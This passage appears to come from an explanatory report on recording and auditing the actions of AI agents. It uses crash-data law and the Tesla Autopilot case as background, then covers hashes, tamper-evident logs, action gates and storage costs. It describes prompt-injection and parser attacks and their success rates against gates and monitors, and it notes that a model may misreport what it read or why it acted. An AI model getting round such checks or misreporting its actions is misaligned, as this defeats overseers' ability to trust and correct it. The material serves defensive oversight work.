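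Electrek treats deliberate concealment as an established fact, which goes further than the order supports. The later trial included testimony that the judge could not have considered in the order, but the article is openly critical of Tesla and omits the judge's earlier finding. It also says Tesla released the file in May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the April order's statement that the plaintiffs had received everything they had requested.

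In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports an award against the company of $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025).

The recovered data supported the plaintiffs' case against Autopilot. Electrek reports that the data showed that Autopilot was steering, that a map flag marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and that no alert told the driver to take over immediately. Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) said that the driver, McGee, had ignored the alerts the car gave that night and had never read the manual. Both accounts of the alerts could be true, because McGee could have ignored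 other alerts without receiving one to take over immediately.

The argument over the missing file may also have affected the verdict. In the same motion, Tesla objected that witnesses had testified for hours about its handling of the data, even though the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. According to Tesla, the judge ruled this evidence irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard it, and still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed consciousness of guilt.

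Tesla reasonably argues that how data was handled in the years after a crash is weak evidence of whether the car was defective beforehand. But its statement that the judge found "no coverup" is somewhat too strong, since she found insufficient evidence of one. Tesla also quoted an expert for the plaintiffs who told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. The expert was not on the jury, so her remark does not establish why it awarded them.

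In a decision made public in February 2026, Judge Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

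The plaintiffs got their evidence because two copies survived for more than five years, one on a server whose owner had failed to find it and the other on a chip in police storage. An agent's operator may have neither kind of copy if the provider deletes its copy after 30 days and the agent worked on a temporary virtual machine.

### What vehicle rules require

Vehicle law has required or standardised crash data for years, but much of that data covers how the car moved rather than what its sensors detected. The US rule on event data recorders, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations, does not require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but it specifies what any recorder they do fit must save, including speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. The rule originally required five seconds of data from before a crash, and in December 2024 the US road safety regulator raised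 this to 20 seconds for later vehicles. The rule's definition of a recorder explicitly excludes audio and video.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car within its lane under set conditions. It requires a separate record of events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes a time and, for some events, a reason. The record shows whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the system had detected.

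For autonomous vehicles, California's Vehicle Code goes further and requires a separate mechanism that saves the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That data must be kept for three years.

| Rule | What it covers | Sensor images | Labels and predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | The car's motion and safety equipment around a crash | No | No |
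| UN Regulation 157 | Times of handovers, emergency manoeuvres and similar events | No | No |
| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Yes, if the system uses cameras | Not expressly |

None of these rules would have guaranteed the evidence in the two cases. The Arizona crash was outside California's jurisdiction, and California's requirement applies to autonomous vehicles, not driver assistance such as Autopilot. A Part 563 record could have confirmed either car's speed but would not have included the changing labels in Tempe or the contents of Tesla's snapshot.

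Even under California's rule, the record of the Tempe crash might have been incomplete. Investigators could have seen the woman's movements in 30 seconds of raw sensor data. But to learn how the software had labelled her, they would have had to rerun the same version of the software on that data, with the usual limits of replay.

Part 563's threshold for recording can also be a problem, because an impact can kill a pedestrian without meeting it. Under the rule, recording generally starts when a car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag deploys. The car in Tempe slowed from 39 to 37 mph in the first 0.7 seconds after it hit the woman, and its airbags did not deploy. Volvo's own modules still saved some data.

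### Few comparable investigations of software agents

For agents that operate screens or hold phone conversations, the evidence of this problem comes more from how the systems and their providers handle data than from investigated cases. Tracing defaults, pruning and providers' deletion rules can leave an investigator without the decisive image or recording, but they do not show how often a real investigation has failed for that reason.

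The Associated Press report on Nabla's medical scribe is closer to a real case because it identifies a product in use that erased the original audio. But the report describes a general practice and does not investigate any one wrong medical note in detail, so it cannot be compared with the reconstruction of the Tempe crash.

Public cases probably understate the problem. No agency like the NTSB routinely investigates a wrong payment or a cancelled hotel booking, and most companies would rather refund the money than publish a report. Those that do investigate may record only "model error", so a reader couldn't tell that the model had received an image with a reminder covering the amounts.

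For the Florida plaintiffs, a death, a serious injury and a claim worth millions justified years of hearings and forensic work. A company that has lost 6,000 on an expense claim has little reason to investigate as thoroughly, even if the same fault could recur in thousands of other payments.

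## What should be recorded, and what does it cost?

The Florida plaintiffs spent about two years trying to obtain one file. An agent's operator can spare later investigators much of that effort by deciding in advance what the harness records, where the images are stored and how long they are kept. Several proposals from 2026 each cover part of this, and they can be combined into one procedure.

### The procedure

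At each step of a run, the harness does five things:

1. It saves the exact bytes of every image or stretch of audio it sends to the model, in a separate store with its own access rules.
2. It writes the hash of each file into the trace, along with a reference to the file.
3. It saves the text of the context and lists the images in it, in order, including any it has replaced with placeholders.
4. It links the resulting action to the newest observation the model had.
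5. It puts the hash of the previous entry into each new entry.

Keeping the files in a separate store follows OpenTelemetry's recommendation for sensitive data, with a hash added to the reference. Uploads can fail unnoticed, so the harness should wait for the store to confirm that the file has arrived before it makes a payment or deletes anything. It doesn't need to wait before a click that only opens a menu.

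The link in step 4 shows only which screenshot was the newest, not which one the model relied on.

### Why a hash is not enough

A company worried about storage or privacy might keep the hashes and delete the images. Nobody could then recover the images, but an investigator could still compare files. If the provider has kept a copy of a screenshot, the investigator can check whether it is identical to the one the harness sent. If steps 11 and 12 have the same hash, the agent received the same image twice, perhaps because its click had no effect. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so different hashes can't show whether two screens looked alike. In the expenses case, an investigator with only the hash couldn't tell whether a reminder covered the amounts.

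Hashes work better for short pieces of text. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package that stores hashes and redacted summaries of an agent's tool inputs, but never the raw values. If the payment system shows 7,400, an investigator can hash that number and compare the result with the log. But an employee could also recover the amount by hashing every number from 1 to 10,000 until one matched. To protect sensitive identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. They add that keyed hashes are no substitute for keeping images.

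### The observation record and the action record

Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records include one for each observation and one for each action. The harness writes both because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

For an agent that works from a screen, the observation record contains the screenshot's hash and a list of regions found by a screen parser, such as buttons and pieces of text. An investigator can search this list without opening the image, and the list can be kept after the image is deleted. But if the parser fails to detect a pop-up, the list will omit it.

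The record also labels where the content came from, how far to trust it and how sensitive it is. Screenshots are hard to label because one image can mix several sources. In the expenses case, the company's application drew the table, an employee wrote the claim descriptions, and a calendar program supplied the reminder. A parser that receives only pixels cannot tell these sources apart. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the harness has to match positions in the image to the page's code or the operating system's window data, or treat the whole screen as untrusted.

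The harness should attach the labels itself rather than read them from the content. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it prevented these misses.

The action record contains the tool, its arguments, the time, the clicked element or coordinates, and a link to the observation. It also identifies the approval behind the action and counts how often the agent has used that approval. This count would show if the agent had paid two claims using a single approval.

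The harness should log two elements for each click, since "clicked element" could mean either. One is the element the model aimed at, which the harness finds by looking up the coordinates in the saved screenshot. The other is the element the model actually clicked, which the harness finds by checking what is under the pointer at the moment of the click. The two differ when something has moved since the screenshot was taken, such as a list that re-sorted or a balloon that drifted.

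The evidence for these visual fields is limited. The 240-run evaluation tested the records on planted faults, and Shah and Kathrotia say web and desktop interfaces still need broader testing.

Simpler formats may leave out observations. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists a timestamp, three identifiers, the type of operation, the "decision rationale" and the outcome. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an internet standard with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a trust level. A log of the payment of 7,400 could include all these fields without showing what was on the screen.

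### Checking the evidence before the click

Zhang and colleagues' evidence-carrying agents gather evidence before an action and use it to decide whether to proceed. Every type of action has a schema, a list of facts that must hold. For a click, the named element must exist at the click's coordinates, match the task and come from a safe source.

Parsers check these facts in the page's code, the screenshot and the accessibility data. For each fact they can confirm, they issue a certificate with its type, value, screen region, source, parser, confidence, time and trust label. A simple program called the gate then compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action if certificates cover every fact. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it requests confirmation first. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing. The system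 logs each decision with its evidence, so an investigator can also see why an action was blocked.

In 200 constructed tasks, the gate allowed none of the 140 unsafe actions, and the agent completed all 60 legitimate tasks. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.67%. In a browser test with 120 tasks, the gate again allowed no unsafe actions, but the agent completed only 85.7% of the legitimate tasks. When the gate used only one parser instead of several, 40% of the attacks that planted a false belief got through.

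Attackers can also target the parsers. Such attacks passed the gate in 15% of 1,500 attempts before Zhang and colleagues strengthened the parsers, and in none of 1,700 afterwards. But in a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on page structure and metadata got past the parser.

Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability that a false claim turns a refusal into permission:

P ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

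Here δ_schema is the chance that the schema omits a necessary fact, δ_impl is the chance that the action bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance that the parsers wrongly confirm an unsupported fact *p*. With invented values of 5% for the schema, 0.1% for a bypass and 0.5% for each of two unsupported facts, the bound is 6.1%, most of it from the schema. The schema term can be much larger in practice. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools unaided, it included only 46% of the facts that experts considered necessary. Corrections and a final expert review, which took less than a minute per tool, raised the share to 100%.

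In the expenses case, the schema for clicks might have allowed the mistake, because the upper approval button existed, its label matched the task and it belonged to the company's own application. To prevent the mistake, the company would have needed to add a rule that the amount in the button's row must equal the amount in the instruction. The gate would then have refused the click, because the page's code contained 7,400 and character recognition found only ",400".

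A certificate records the parser's reading of an image but not the image itself. If the parser fills in a hidden digit incorrectly and certifies "1,400" with 93% confidence, an investigator needs the image to discover the error.

### Protecting the log from changes

The company that keeps the log may have a reason to alter it after a costly mistake. A hash chain reveals most changes but can miss those at the end of the log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness in a signed log. Its checks caught altered entries and forged signatures, but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing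 recorded how long the log should be.

An operator could also delete a whole day's entries and recompute the chain. According to Zorz, preventing this requires an outside witness who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain instead of a witness. It combines the hashes of 100 events into a Merkle tree, which lets an auditor verify one event without seeing the others, and publishes a single 32-byte value for the group. In its tests, this method detected every edit, deletion, reordering and rival version of the log.

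Structured entries also make a long log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain-text log for a particular safety check, they got 79 matches, and only one was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers designed both the queries and the simulated incident, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

Agent Flight Recorder's eight fields cover the proposed action, policy checks, human approval, execution, effects, sources in the context, code versions and delegation. A screenshot's hash could go under sources, but there is no specific field for how the harness resized an image or which images were in the context. The design omits the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It also can't record an action that bypasses the recorder. If the company loses the stored content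 and has no other copy, the published hash proves only that a log existed.

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) combine a signed hash chain with a check before each tool call. Their software extracts text from the call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and data leaks, such as malicious database commands. It can hold high-risk calls until a person approves them. It blocked all 48 attacks in their test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries.

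A click at (812, 440) contains two numbers and no suspicious text, so these patterns would not catch it. The log would correctly show that the click passed the check, but not what the agent saw.

### What recording costs

Writing the text records takes very little time. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the median time was 16 microseconds for an observation record, 12.5 for a record of the assembled context and 22.1 for an action record. The average size across all their record types was 524 bytes. Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

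Logging can be slower in a real product. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured 39 to 56 microseconds for a log entry written in memory, but a median of 6.34 milliseconds in a product that wrote to a database. The AEGIS check adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at least 23.1 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. These delays are small compared with model calls, which often take several seconds.

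At the speeds measured in *cua-speedrun*, capturing and transferring an extra screenshot before a click takes around half a second, about 60 times as long as the AEGIS check. A company might accept that delay before a payment but not before every click.

Images account for most of the storage. *Proof of Execution* (2026) estimates that the captured inputs of an agent with a long context may add 10 to 100 times the size of its event log. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for a thousand text records.

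Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, each with 50 steps and one new 600,000-byte screenshot per step. Storing each image once takes 300 gigabytes a day. If each step also produces an observation record, a context record and an action record of the sizes Shah and Kathrotia measured, the three together add 1,631 bytes per step, or about 0.8 gigabytes a day. The images take up about 370 times as much space as the records.

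Keeping everything for 150 days would require 45 terabytes, which would cost $900 a month at an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month. Processing the images costs far more. At 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot, the model receives 500 to 900 million image tokens a day, even if the harness sends each image only once. That costs $500 to $900 a day at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens.

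Protecting the log could cost more than storing the images. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing hashes on a low-cost blockchain costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. At that rate, the 1.5 million records in this example would cost $34.50 a day, or just over $1,000 a month. Publishing a hash for each group of 1,000 events would cut this to about $100 a month, but would leave more of the newest entries unprotected until the next hash is published. An outside witness may be cheaper than a blockchain.

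Audio takes up less space. A five-minute call stored as uncompressed speech, with 16,000 two-byte samples a second, needs 9.6 megabytes, so 10,000 such calls would need 96 gigabytes. Cutting out the silences would save space, but an investigator could no longer tell how long a caller hesitated.

### Storing less, and what that gives up

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions or only the changes between frames, but do not measure the savings. The figures below continue the illustration, with the assumptions that cropping keeps a quarter of each file, a fifth of the image changes between steps, and each run contains two consequential actions, such as payments.

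| What the company keeps | Per day | For 150 days | What an investigator may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every screenshot | 300 GB | 45 TB | No image the model received |
| A quarter of each screen, around the click | 75 GB | 11.3 TB | Pop-ups and planted instructions elsewhere on the screen |
| A full image every ten steps, and only the changes in between | 84 GB | 12.6 TB | The original files, and up to ten images if one full image is lost |
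| Four images around each consequential action | 48 GB | 7.2 TB | Earlier mistakes, and actions nobody had classed as consequential |

Cropping is the riskiest of these savings because the harness selects a region before anyone knows which part of the image will matter. In a wide table, the amount may be far from the approval button, so a crop around the button could omit it. The hash of the full screenshot can't verify the crop, so the crop needs its own hash.

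Storing only the changes can preserve every pixel if the software ignores none of them. But the rebuilt image may not have the same bytes as the PNG the harness sent, and its hash would then differ. A second hash, computed from the pixels, would still match. Software that ignores small changes saves more space but may discard a loading spinner or a changed digit.

The last option is to keep the three images in the context before each consequential action and the first screenshot after it. This is enough to trace a payment that goes wrong at the final click, but not one that goes wrong because the agent misread an amount at step 6 and relied on its own note at step 30.

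A company can combine two of these options by keeping every image for seven days and then only the images around consequential actions for the rest of the 150 days. That needs about 9 terabytes, a fifth of the full archive. Investigators would have every image for errors that somebody notices within a week, and the most important images for complaints that arrive months later. Taking an extra screenshot just before each consequential action would add 12 gigabytes a day.

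### Protecting the people in the pictures

Storage is cheap, so privacy is the stronger objection to keeping images. An archive of 500,000 screens a day could expose salaries, medical appointments and private messages to a thief, and managers might use it to monitor employees. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects, keeps and redacts evidence. Redaction, encryption, restricted access and short retention each deal with part of the problem.

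AWS recommends removing personal data before a log reaches storage. For a screenshot, software has to find the sensitive text and cover it, which may also cover the evidence. If it paints a black box over the calendar reminder because it mentions a hospital, the investigator sees two amounts with their first digits hidden but can't tell whether the reminder or the redaction hid them. A filter that removes financial data might black out both amounts completely.

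A better method covers the words in the reminder but leaves its outline visible, and logs where each black box is and why it was added. The harness should record hashes of both the original and the redacted copy. Once the original is gone, however, nobody can check whether the redaction hid anything else. For example, a tone over a caller's name in a recording may also hide the word "don't" next to it.

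With encryption, a company can keep the original for a while without making it widely readable. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's content with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole group can derive the key for every event in it.

Encryption also helps with deletion. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log that erases encrypted content but keeps the entries and their hashes, so the chain remains intact. If a company deletes keys instead, it also has to destroy or replace the group key, which can recreate the deleted keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that such deletion always satisfies the GDPR. The company also shouldn't put the images in unalterable storage, which AWS recommends for compliance logs, because it might then be unable to honour a deletion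 request.

Access can depend on a person's job. Engineers who monitor response times need only the text records and perhaps the redacted images. An investigator could open an original with a second person's approval, and the system would log that access.

AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. The employee in the earlier example complained after 122 days, when even operational logs kept for the full 90 days would have been deleted. When somebody reports an error, the company should suspend deletion of the records for that run and for similar runs that may contain the same fault.

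### The complete record of the 7,400

With this procedure, the log of the expenses run would no longer consist of two lines. For the faulty payment, it might contain:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Approve the employee's claim for 1,400; from the manager, trusted |
| Observation 11 | Screen of 1280 × 800 captured at 10:42:07.2, shrunk to 1280 × 720; hash and reference of the image sent; untrusted |
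| Parsed regions | From the image: ",400" in both rows, with a calendar reminder over the amounts. From the page's code: 7,400 above 1,400 |
| Context | Screenshots 9 to 11, placeholders for 1 to 8, and the full text |
| Model's reply | Click at (812, 440) in screenshot 11 |
| Extra screenshot | Captured at 10:42:13.3, not sent to the model; claims in the same order |
| Action | Click at (812, 489) on the screen at 10:42:13.8; approval button for 7,400; linked to observation 11; no human approval |
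| Result | Payment of 7,400 approved; reference to screenshot 12 |
| Protection | Hash of the previous entry; latest hash sent to an outside witness |

The investigator first opens screenshot 11 and sees that the reminder covers both first digits. The model therefore didn't misread a visible digit. Screenshots 9 and 10 show the login page and the main menu, so it couldn't have read the amounts there either.

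The coordinate conversion was correct, because 440 × 800/720 is about 489. The claims were still in the same order half a second before the click, so the screenshot is very unlikely to have been stale, although the list could have changed in that last half-second. The image and the text contain no visible planted instruction. Someone could still have altered the image in a way that affects a model but that people don't notice, so the investigator can't completely rule out tampering.

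The obscured screen is now by far the most likely cause. The record still doesn't show why the model chose the upper button instead of closing the reminder or asking the manager. But if the provider still offers the same model, the investigator can send it the saved input again, then a copy of the image without the reminder and with both amounts restored.

If the model chooses the upper button in nine of 20 trials with the reminder and in none of 20 without it, the company has good evidence that the reminder contributed to the error. It can turn off notifications on the agent's desktop and require the agent to ask when it can't read an amount. Paying for a model with better vision wouldn't have helped, because the missing digits were not in the image.
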